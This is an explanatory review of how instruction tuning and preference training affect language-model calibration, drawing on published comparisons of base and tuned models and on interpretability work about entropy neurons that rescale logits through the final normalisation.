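# Whether instruction tuning and RLHF change the components that regulate a language model's confidence

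## Calibration, post-training and how a model turns its last layer into probabilities

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and these probabilities can serve as a measure of confidence. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, if it puts 80% on its chosen letter in a large number of multiple-choice questions, about 80% of those answers should be correct. Good calibration helps people decide when to rely on an answer and when to check it.

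Developers build these models in two phases. Pretraining on a large body of text yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training covers all later training and yields the tuned model that companies sell or release as a "chat" or "instruct" version. Base models are usually fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but tuned models are usually overconfident, meaning that the probabilities they give their answers exceed how often the answers are right. Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a trained network, has found neurons and attention heads in base models that raise or lower confidence. Post-training may worsen calibration by disturbing these components.

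### Measuring calibration

Most work on calibration uses the definition in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017): among all predictions with confidence p, a fraction p should be right. A model that answers 100 questions with 90% confidence each and gets 70 right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, so it can't be measured from a single answer. It is also separate from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that has 0.7 confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time. That model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

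A reliability diagram groups predictions into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The 100 answers above would make one point, at a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent five answers or five thousand.

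Expected calibration error (ECE) takes those numbers into account and reduces the diagram to a single figure:

ECE = Σ (predictions in bin ÷ all predictions) × |accuracy of bin − average confidence of bin|

For the 100 answers alone, ECE is 0.20. Adding 300 answers at 60% confidence, 180 of them correct, creates a new bin with no gap between confidence and accuracy. ECE drops to 100/400 × 0.20 = 0.05, although the model is just as overconfident on the original 100 answers. ECE also doesn't show whether the model is over- or underconfident, because it uses the absolute value of each gap.

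Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on choices that differ between papers. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins and counted only the confidence in the top prediction. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used 10 bins and counted the probabilities of all four options in each question, so the average includes options that the model nearly rules out. ECEs from the two papers are therefore not on the same scale. Comparing a base model with its tuned version within one paper is much safer.

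Many papers therefore also report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The 100 overconfident answers score 0.25, and would score 0.21 if confidence were lowered to 0.7 on every answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can move its ECE towards zero by predicting its overall accuracy every time. The Brier score is lowest only when the probabilities match the true frequencies.

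A language model's confidence can be measured from its token probabilities, from verbalized confidence ("I am 80% sure"), or from behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. The same model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The neurons and heads that regulate confidence act on token probabilities, so any damage to them should appear there first.

Pretraining gives a reason to expect good token-level calibration from a base model. It minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. In expectation, this loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. No real model reaches that minimum, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an argument for calibration that doesn't require it. If a model overrates, as a group, the outputs to which it gives more than a certain probability,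 then multiplying their probabilities by a factor s slightly below 1 and renormalising lowers the loss. The slope of the loss at s = 1 is exactly the size of the miscalibration. Training that can make this simple adjustment should already have made it. The argument covers one threshold at a time, which is weaker than a low ECE, and it applies only while the loss and the kind of text remain the same as in training.

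### The stages of post-training

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sorts the methods of post-training into instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model on example prompts with good responses. The loss is the same cross-entropy as in pretraining, but is computed only on the response tokens. It therefore still rewards calibration, but on a narrow set of example responses instead of the wide range of text used in pretraining.

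Preference training changes the objective itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the answers they prefer more highly. The language model then trains towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write out the ideal solution of this problem:

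new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model gives two answers probabilities of 70% and 30%, β is 0.5, and the more likely answer's reward is higher by 1. At the optimum, the model gives that answer a probability of about 95%. The answer is no more likely to be true than before, and truth affects the formula only to the extent that the reward tracks it. Actual training stops short of the optimum but moves the probabilities in this direction.

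Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO) to reach the same optimum without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO trains directly on the preference pairs and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with a deterministic, rule-based verifier (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). The verifier might check the final answer to a mathematics problem, or whether a response follows a formatting instruction. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the model's developers preferred RLVR to RLHF because every prompt in their data allowed such a check, which avoided the noise of a reward model.

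The proportions have shifted a good deal. By Lambert's account, OpenAI's InstructGPT, the standard early recipe, used about 10,000 instruction examples and then RLHF on 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million instruction examples, about a million preference pairs and some 10,000 checkable prompts. Several recent recipes end by distilling multiple specialised models into one. The calibration literature therefore often uses "RLHF" loosely for the whole package, and comparing a base model with the finished product does not show which part of the package caused which change.

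Checkpoints from between the stages help with this. The Allen Institute for AI released them for its Olmo 3 models, which went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Even the Olmo 3 base model is not a completely clean baseline, because the developers mixed instruction data and worked-out reasoning into a late phase of base training to prepare for post-training.

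Post-training also introduces the chat template, which wraps every message in special markers that open and close each turn and label it as the system's, the user's or the assistant's. The prompt ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. A base model normally gets plain text instead, so comparing it with a tuned model inside its template changes both the training and the prompt format. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two by running tuned models with and without the template, on six pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. In their template condition, the assistant's turn already begins with "Answer:", so the next token should be one of the four answer letters. Without a prefix like this, a tuned model may well open with "Sure" or "Certainly", and its first-token probabilities are then a poor guide to its answer.

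### From the residual stream to a probability

The components that regulate confidence act near the end of the network, and how they work depends on the order of the last few steps. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes these steps for the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models.

The model keeps a vector, called the residual stream, at every token position. In GPT-2 Small, an early model that researchers still use because it is small, this vector has 768 entries. Each layer adds to the stream through attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream's entries and applies a nonlinear function to get a single number, its activation. It then multiplies a fixed vector,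 its output weights, by that activation and adds the result to the stream.

After the last layer, the model applies a final normalisation to the stream. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. RMSNorm, common in newer models, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. With either method, doubling the entire stream makes almost no difference to the result, so a component's contribution matters only in proportion to the rest of the stream.

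The unembedding matrix then turns the normalised vector into one number per token, the logit; in GPT-2 that means going from 768 numbers to 50,257. Finally the softmax function turns logits into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of them all. Adding 5 to every logit changes nothing, since the extra factor cancels. Multiplying or dividing every logit does change the probabilities, and temperature is the number by which one divides. A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show it:

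| Token | Logit | Probability | Logit at temperature 2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 84% | 2 | 63% |
| B | 2 | 11% | 1 | 23% |
| C | 1 | 4% | 0.5 | 14% |
| Entropy | | 0.52 nats | | 0.91 nats |

Entropy measures the spread of the distribution. It is the sum of each probability times its natural logarithm, with the sign reversed. With three tokens, it ranges from 0, when one token has all the probability, to about 1.10 nats, when all three are equally likely. Halving the logits has made the model much less confident, but A still ranks above B, and B above C. A model that always picks its top token would therefore give the same answers, with the same accuracy, at either temperature.

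Confidence can therefore change because all logits shrink or grow together, or because some tokens gain on others. Entropy neurons mainly scale all logits together, through the final normalisation, whereas token-frequency neurons and copy-suppression heads shift particular tokens. Whether either kind of change improves calibration depends on how often the model is right, which entropy does not measure. If the top token in cases like the one in the table is right 84% of the time, the original logits were well calibrated and temperature 2 makes the model underconfident. If it is right 63% of the time, the original logits were overconfident and temperature 2 corrects them.

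### Four claims and three meanings of "altered"

The suspicion that post-training spoils calibration by disturbing confidence-regulating components is a chain of four claims:

1. Post-training harms calibration.
2. Identifiable components of a language model regulate its confidence.
3. Post-training alters those components.
4. That alteration causes the harm to calibration.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. A tuned model's entropy neurons might all still work while its earlier layers produce much larger gaps between the logits, and those gaps would then cause the overconfidence. The neurons might also change in a direction that offsets part of the overconfidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares entropy neurons before and after post-training, which provides direct evidence on whether they change. Showing that a change causes overconfidence also requires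 an intervention, such as giving the tuned model the base model's version of the components and measuring whether its calibration error falls by more than it does with randomly chosen neurons.

"Altered" also needs a definition, because a component can change in its weights, its activity or its effect on the output. Its weights have changed if the stored numbers differ between the two models. Some difference is expected wherever training has updated them, so only the size of the difference is informative. A neuron's activity has changed if its activations differ on the same question, which can happen even with identical weights if earlier layers or the chat template supply a different input.

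A neuron's effect on the output can change even when its weights and activity do not. For example, a neuron might add 1 to the logit of one of two competing tokens. If the two logits were equal, that token's probability rises from 50% to 73%. If post-training has already put its logit 6 above the other's, the same addition raises the probability from 99.8% to 99.9%. Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with, say, its average and measures how the output changes. It would show a large effect in the first model and almost none in the second.

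Post-training can change the weights in one part of a network and the activity in another. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied how well base models and their tuned versions judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Post-training made the answers worse on average. For two models with checkpoints from each stage, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another and traced the weights responsible for the change to the early layers. Laubrock also swapped internal states between checkpoints and found that, from the middle of the network onwards, the states at the positions after the text, where the question is, carried the change. A similar change upstream could make a confidence-regulating neuron in the final layer behave quite differently even if its own weights stayed the same.

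## How much calibration is lost, at which stage, and in what form

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues make the most direct comparison of base and tuned models. They ran the six tuned models both inside the chat template and with the base models' plain prompt. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and measured each model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the four answer letters.

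| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
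| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 68% | 73% | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Every tuned model had a higher calibration error than its base model, and the template raised the error further in all six cases. The Brier score also got worse for all six, although higher accuracy alone would tend to improve it.

On average, tuning accounts for most of the calibration loss and the template for only a little, but in the Llama models the template accounts for about half. In Llama 3.1 8B, tuning adds 0.051 to the ECE and the template adds another 0.049. In the 70B model, the template adds slightly more than tuning does. In Qwen3 4B, tuning adds 0.197 and the template only 0.002. Size also seems to matter. In each family, the smaller model's ECE rises by about twice as much as the larger one's, or more, but two sizes per family are too few to establish a trend.

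The published ECE for tuned Gemma 3 4B is 0.421, which seems too high for the method Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe, an average over all four options. A model that is right 58% of the time and always puts 100% on its chosen letter would have an ECE of about 0.21 on that average, or about 0.42 if only the chosen letters counted. The table therefore probably covers only the chosen letters. If so, tuned Gemma 3 4B puts nearly all the probability on one letter in nearly every question, and that letter is wrong about 42% of the time. The comparison between columns holds either way, as long as the same method produced them all.

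Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were, using three methods. In P(True), they showed the model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct and took the probability of "true" as the confidence. In the other two, they asked for a percentage or for a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". The models rated each of the four options separately, so a model that gave 100% to every option would have an ECE of 0.75.

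The base models were better calibrated than their tuned versions on all three methods, with and without the template. With P(True), the average ECE rose from 0.10 in the base models to 0.27 in the tuned models with the plain prompt and 0.29 with the template. The template lowered the P(True) error in three of the six tuned models and raised it in the other three. Even the base models gave poorly calibrated percentages, with an average ECE of 0.39. Tuned Gemma 3 4B reached 0.71, which is close to the maximum and means it gave very high percentages to right and wrong options alike.

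These results support the claim that tuned models are less calibrated than base models, at least for recent open-weight models on multiple-choice questions. They don't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the six tuned models are final releases that went through several stages of training.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in developers' public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Olmo 3. They name OpenAI's older GPT-4 technical report, which documents how RLHF affected that model's calibration, as a notable exception. They present their review as an illustration rather than a full survey, but the lack of published results means that nearly all the evidence on current models comes from outsiders who test open weights.

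### Which stage does the damage

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's base models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, provided the prompt labelled the options with letters. Their calibration became much worse when "none of the above" replaced the last option, because the models chose it too rarely. Versions of the same models trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless were very poorly calibrated. The researchers expected this, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. But they compared the models only before and after the whole training process, so we can't tell from this result whether the reward or another part of the training caused the loss.

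Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, separated the stages. They tuned LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, on one of two instruction datasets. Alpaca consists of 52,000 instructions and responses that an OpenAI model generated from 175 seed tasks. OpenAssistant consists of conversations written by thousands of volunteers, and Zhu and colleagues used about 11,000 of them. They cut the datasets to the same size for the comparison and trained for three epochs (passes over the data). Some runs updated all the weights, while others used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones.

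Instruction tuning generally harmed calibration on ordinary text, factual completions and MMLU. Full tuning on Alpaca did the most harm. OpenAssistant did less, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to its greater variety. With LoRA, the calibration error often changed by only about 0.001 as training continued. On MMLU, a single epoch on OpenAssistant, or on Alpaca with LoRA, left the model better calibrated than the base model, but further epochs of full tuning on OpenAssistant quickly reversed that gain.

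Zhu and colleagues then applied RLHF to the model that had been through three epochs of Alpaca, using PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. Calibration got no worse, even after three epochs of RLHF. However, this stage used LoRA, which had prevented most of the harm during instruction tuning, and it started from a model that was already badly calibrated. The experiment therefore shows that light RLHF need not add to existing damage, but not that RLHF is harmless in general or that instruction tuning alone causes the loss.

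Further evidence against instruction tuning comes from Dolly, a model made by instruction-tuning the base model Pythia. Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, asked both to sort sentences from medical abstracts into four classes, according to the kind of causal claim they make. Neither model could do the task, and their accuracy stayed close to the 25% that guessing would give. Pythia's probabilities reflected this, with an entropy of 1.32 nats where the maximum for four options is 1.39. Dolly's did not:

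| | Accuracy | Entropy (nats) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 7B | 25% | 1.32 | 0.131 |
| Dolly 7B | 24% | 0.91 | 0.363 |
| Pythia 12B | 23% | 1.32 | 0.149 |
| Dolly 12B | 21% | 0.53 | 0.564 |

Accuracy hardly moves, so almost all of the added error comes from higher confidence.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the stages. They study open-ended questions, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different tokens. To measure confidence, they draw 50 responses, group them by meaning and take the share of the largest group. If the largest group is "Paris", with 35 responses, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. The term "semantic calibration" refers to calibration by this measure.

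Their theory of why base models have this property extends the previous section's cross-entropy argument. Suppose a model has 70% confidence on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Whenever confidence is 70%, one could lower the probability of every response in the leading group and raise the probability of the other responses to compensate. If we treat all other answers as one group, lowering 70% to 60% reduces the average loss from 0.696 to 0.673 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind, at any confidence level, would lower its loss.

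The proof doesn't show that real models reach that state, so Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining leaves no easy improvement unused, an assumption with partial theoretical support. An improvement is easy only if the network can make it from the first token onwards, which requires predicting the spread of its own answers before writing any of them. That is plausible when the question is the capital of France, but much less so for a long calculation, where the answer emerges only as the model works it out.

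The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, because these methods replace the cross-entropy loss, but it doesn't rule calibration out. Instruction tuning keeps that loss, so on this view it should harm calibration less.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on base and tuned models from several families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. Many tuned models were overconfident. They compared training stages in one lineage, using the base model Mistral 7B, an instruction-tuned version, and a version trained with both instruction tuning and DPO. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

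Zhu and colleagues' results conflict with the theory less than they appear to, because the theory concerns loss on new text of the same kind as the training text. Instruction tuning on Alpaca minimises cross-entropy on a narrow set of responses, so the theory does not predict how well calibrated the model will be on exam questions. Repeated epochs make calibration worse, since a model can lower its training loss by becoming more certain of the exact responses it has already seen, while its loss on new text rises. This fits the finding that harm grew with the number of epochs and was smaller with more varied data. Zhu and colleagues also measured calibration on single tokens, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues measured it on the meaning of whole answers.

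So instruction tuning can seriously harm calibration by itself, and preference training can harm it even where instruction tuning did little damage. How much each contributes in a current model is unknown. The Olmo 3 checkpoints from between the stages would allow a clean test on one recent model, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that the Olmo 3 report contains no calibration results.

### A measure on which tuning can help

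Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured entropy calibration instead and got a different result. They had models continue Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. For each model, they compared the average entropy per token of its predictions as it wrote its own text with its average log loss (cross-entropy) per token on text written by people. A model is entropy-calibrated when the two are equal, meaning that its uncertainty matches its actual loss.

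By this measure, base models are poorly calibrated. Their entropy is too high, and the excess grows with the length of the text. A base model is trained only on human text, but when it generates text, it continues from its own earlier tokens, including any odd ones. Small errors build up, and its predictions become increasingly spread out. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones on articles and stories, though they were better on code.

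Instruction tuning reduced the excess in entropy but raised log loss on human text. In the Qwen2.5 family, the largest tuned models ended with too little entropy, although Cao and colleagues found that the pattern across sizes did not hold in every family. Lowering a base model's temperature to between 0.8 and 0.95 also reduced the excess and raised log loss.

The error can therefore move closer to zero while the model gets worse at predicting human text. Suppose a base model has an entropy of 2.8 nats and a log loss of 2.4, an error of +0.4. If tuning lowers the entropy to 2.5 and raises the log loss to 2.6, the error becomes −0.1.

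Entropy calibration compares two overall averages, without scoring answers as right or wrong or checking each level of confidence, so it can improve while ECE on MMLU gets worse. The results are compatible with a single change, in which tuning narrows the model's distributions. A base model's confidence is about right on multiple-choice questions, so narrowing causes overconfidence there. When the model generates long passages, its distributions are too broad, and some narrowing helps.

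### Uniform rescaling, varying rescaling and reordering

A rise in ECE shows that confidence and accuracy have moved apart, but not what happened to the logits. There are three possibilities that matter for finding the cause:

| Form of damage | What happens to the logits | What one temperature can repair | How it shows in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rescaling | All logits grow by the same factor on every question | All of it | A temperature fitted on one task also works on others |
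| Rescaling that varies with the input | All logits for a question grow together, but by a different factor on each question | Only the average | After the correction, some topics are still overconfident and others underconfident |
| Reordering | Some answers gain so much on others that they change places | The average confidence, but not the choice of answer | The base and tuned models choose different answers |

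Comparing the base and tuned models question by question could distinguish uniform rescaling, rescaling that varies by question, and reordering. For each pair of answers to a question, one could plot the difference between their logits in the tuned model against the same difference in the base model. Under uniform rescaling, all the points lie on one straight line through the origin, with a slope above 1. If the rescaling varies by question, each question's points lie on their own line. If tuning reorders the answers, the difference changes sign for some pairs.

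The best evidence for uniform rescaling comes from Kadavath and colleagues. They found that dividing the logits of their RLHF models by the same temperature, 2.5, largely repaired calibration on three evaluations. In a choice between two options, this temperature lowers a confidence of 90% to 71%, and 99% to 86%. They also cite earlier work on gender bias, in which RLHF models scored very similarly to a base model at a lower temperature.

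They called this a quick experiment, and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot fix. Training has become much more intensive since 2022. Even a successful temperature correction doesn't show that training changed the model's confidence uniformly, because calibration is averaged over questions. Suppose that, after the correction, a model has 80% confidence on each of 100 arithmetic questions and 100 history questions. If it gets 70 of the arithmetic questions and 90 of the history questions right, its overall accuracy is 80% and its ECE is zero, even though it is overconfident in arithmetic and underconfident in history.

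AUROC can help show whether tuning has rescaled a model's confidence uniformly. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense define it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A uniform rescaling leaves AUROC unchanged when there are two options and usually changes it little when there are more. A rescaling that varies across questions can lower it considerably, for instance by inflating confidence most on the topics where the model is weakest. A clear fall in AUROC with no change in the chosen answers would therefore count against a uniform rescaling.

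There is little evidence that tuning rescales confidence by different amounts on different topics. Nakkiran and colleagues found that tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on grade-school mathematics but overconfident on a harder set of mostly competition-level problems. A correction that only raises or only lowers confidence can't fix both. But base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on both sets, so tuning can't be the whole explanation. Confidence was also measured by sampling complete solutions, so differences in how the models reason could produce the same pattern without any rescaling at the final answer. A better test would fit a separate temperature to each topic in the base and tuned models, and check whether the temperatures vary more across topics after tuning.

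Tasks with a known probability show the loss of entropy more directly. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave models sentences such as one about drawing a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. The probability of "red" should be 50.2%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. Across eight open-weight models, entropy was lower in the tuned version than in the base version by an average of 0.35 nats on marbles, 0.25 on short word problems and 0.82 on picking a number at random from a range. On the first two tasks, a fixed rule that puts 70% on whichever option has the larger number did better than every tuned model.

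The comparison has two flaws. First, only the tuned models were given an additional instruction to match their probabilities to the numbers, though if this had any effect, it should have made the loss of entropy smaller. Second, the base models often put much of their probability on words that were not among the options. In the marble task, they put only 30% to 54% on the two colours. This problem was smallest in the random-number task, where the base models put at least 82% on valid answers, and entropy also fell most in that task.

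These tasks also offer a possible case of reordering. With some pairs of colours, GPT-4o-mini put most of the probability on whichever colour came first in the sentence, regardless of the numbers. When the first colour is the rarer one, this order is wrong, and changing the temperature can't correct it. But OpenAI has not released a base version for comparison, so we can't tell whether tuning created the bias. If the base model already slightly preferred the first option, larger logits after tuning would make that preference much stronger without changing the order.

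It is easier to show on MMLU that tuning reorders answers. In the results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B rises from 49.5% to 57.0% with the prompt format held fixed. The model must have changed its answer on at least 7.5% of the questions, and probably more, since some changes will have been for the worse. Accuracy also rose in the other five pairs, so tuning reordered some answers in all six. But higher accuracy brings an overconfident model closer to calibration, so the added calibration error must come from confidence that rose more than accuracy did.

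Results from Pythia and Dolly can't settle the question because these models are only guessing. A model that guesses among four options should give each one a probability of 25%, and a very high temperature brings the probabilities close to that no matter how tuning changed the logits.

### What preference training does to the odds

The ideal solution of preference training, which the previous section stated without a derivation, gives some idea of which form to expect. Let q(y) be the starting model's probability for answer y, p(y) the new probability and r(y) the reward. RLHF looks for the p that makes this quantity as large as possible:

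J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln( p(y) ÷ q(y) )

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to p, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. The candidate for the best p is the earlier formula, now written with its normalising factor Z:

p\*(y) = q(y) exp( r(y) ÷ β ) ÷ Z

Z is the sum of q(y) exp( r(y) ÷ β ) over all answers, and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β ln( p\*(y) ÷ q(y) ) + β ln Z. If we put this into J(p), q cancels and leaves:

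J(p) = β ln Z − β Σ p(y) ln( p(y) ÷ p\*(y) )

The remaining sum is the KL divergence between p and p\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. Since β ln Z doesn't depend on p, the best choice is p = p\*.

In terms of logits, the optimum adds r(y) ÷ β to each answer's logit, whereas a temperature divides all the logits by one number. The difference appears as soon as there are three answers. Suppose the starting model gives them 60%, 30% and 10%, and β is 0.5:

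| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Odds of B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 3 to 1 |
| Reward of 1 for A only | 91.7% | 6.2% | 2.1% | 3 to 1 |
| Temperature of about 0.29 | 91.7% | 8.1% | 0.2% | 47 to 1 |
| Reward of 1 for C only | 36.6% | 18.3% | 45.1% | 1 to 2.5 |

The reward for A and the low temperature produce the same confidence in A. If A is right 60% of the time in such cases, both leave the model equally overconfident, and a reliability diagram for its top answers looks the same for both. But the odds between B and C differ. They stay at 3 to 1 under the reward, because neither was rewarded, and rise to 47 to 1 at the low temperature. A reward for C changes the order of the answers, which no temperature does. Preference training can therefore cause any mixture of rescaling, uneven shifts and reordering, depending on the rewards.

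RLHF can also have exactly the same effect as a change in temperature. If the reward is proportional to the starting model's own log-probability, so that r(y) = c ln q(y), the optimum is proportional to q(y) raised to the power 1 + c ÷ β, which is equivalent to multiplying every logit by 1 + c ÷ β. With c equal to 1.5β, the factor is 2.5, and the temperature that Kadavath and colleagues used would undo it exactly. This might happen roughly if raters tended to prefer the answers that were already most likely under the starting model. But real rewards are for whole responses rather than answer letters, so the formula is only a rough guide to how the letters' probabilities change.

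The odds among the less likely answers help test whether entropy neurons are responsible. A component that scales all logits together can produce the 47 to 1 in the table, but not the 3 to 1. If tuning raises a model's confidence in its top answer but leaves the odds among the others unchanged, entropy neurons are unlikely to be the cause. If those odds stretch as they would under a lower temperature, entropy neurons could be the cause, but so could a reward that favoured answers that were already likely.

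## How entropy neurons adjust confidence

A neuron in the last layer can affect the output only by adding to the residual stream, which then goes through the final normalisation and the unembedding. Entropy neurons have large output weights but directly hardly change any token's logit relative to the others, even though one would expect such large weights to raise some logits and lower others.

In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) found neurons of this kind in GPT-2 Medium. Each of the last six layers had at least one neuron that was almost always among the layer's 100 most active, out of 4,096. These neurons had exceptionally large weights, but their projection onto the vocabulary was close to uniform, so they favoured no particular tokens. Katz and Belinkov guessed that the neurons add something like a constant bias to the residual stream, but did not test this by intervening on them.

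In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) independently found entropy neurons. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so a neuron that keeps large weights probably lowers the loss enough to offset the penalty. In a retrained copy of GPT-2 Medium, the neuron with the 15th-largest weights had the smallest direct effect on the logits of any neuron in the model. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed its activation at higher values, the divisor in the final normalisation rose sharply and the model became less confident, while the rank of the correct token stayed mostly the same. They proposed that the neuron works much like a temperature.

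### Where the output weights point

A neuron's direct effect on a token's logit depends on the angle between the neuron's output weights, w, and the token's row in the unembedding matrix, u. Stolfo and colleagues summarise these effects in a measure called LogitVar:

LogitVar(w) = variance, over all tokens, of (u · w) ÷ (|u| |w|)

Here u · w is the dot product, and |u| and |w| are the lengths of the vectors. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, so making the weights larger does not change LogitVar. The measure uses the variance because adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities. Stolfo and colleagues identified six neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that have large weights but a low LogitVar. They label each neuron by layer and position, so 11.2378 is neuron 2378 in layer 11 (the last layer, counting from zero).

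To find out where these weights point, Stolfo and colleagues computed the singular value decomposition of the unembedding. For GPT-2 Small, this gives 768 perpendicular directions in the residual stream, each with a singular value that measures how much the logits change in total when the vector entering the unembedding moves one unit in that direction. The singular values fall almost to zero at around the 755th direction. Stolfo and colleagues treat the last 12 directions as an "effective null space", meaning that movement along them has very little effect on the logits rather than none. All six entropy neurons write almost entirely into this space.

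The fraction of a neuron's weight norm that lies in the null space is called ρ:

ρ = length of the part of w in the null space ÷ length of w

If w pointed in a random direction, ρ would be about √(12 ÷ 768), or 0.125, so a ρ near 1 is very unlikely to arise by chance. But even at a ρ of 0.95, the part of w outside the null space is 31% as long as w, because the two parts of w are perpendicular. For LLaMA2 7B, Stolfo and colleagues used the last 40 of 4,096 directions and again found a distinct group of neurons that write mostly into them. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) also uses LogitVar and ρ to select entropy neurons in several other models.

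The existence of a null space is surprising, since the unembedding has far more outputs than inputs and could use every direction. Dropout, which randomly zeroes some values during training, may partly explain this, because it encourages the model to store information redundantly. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout. The version with dropout had lower singular values, especially among the ten or so smallest. They did not compare the two versions' entropy neurons, so the link between dropout and entropy neurons remains a conjecture.

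### How a longer vector lowers confidence

The final normalisation turns a write into the null space into a change in confidence. Let x be the residual stream without the neuron's contribution and after subtraction of its mean, and let d be its number of entries. The standard deviation of the entries is |x| ÷ √d. With the learned scale absorbed into the unembedding matrix U, and the learned offset set aside for now, the logits are:

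logits = √d × U x ÷ |x|

The neuron then adds a vector a, which is its output weights multiplied by its activation. If a lies entirely in the null space, U a = 0 and the numerator stays the same. If a is also perpendicular to x, Pythagoras' theorem gives the new length:

new logits = √d × U x ÷ √(|x|² + |a|²) = old logits × |x| ÷ √(|x|² + |a|²)

All the logits shrink by the same factor, as they would at a temperature of √(|x|² + |a|²) ÷ |x|. RMSNorm gives the same result. In the earlier example, tokens A, B and C have logits of 4, 2 and 1. If the write a is √3 times as long as the stream x, adding it makes the stream √(1 + 3) = 2 times as long, and the logits halve to 2, 1 and 0.5.

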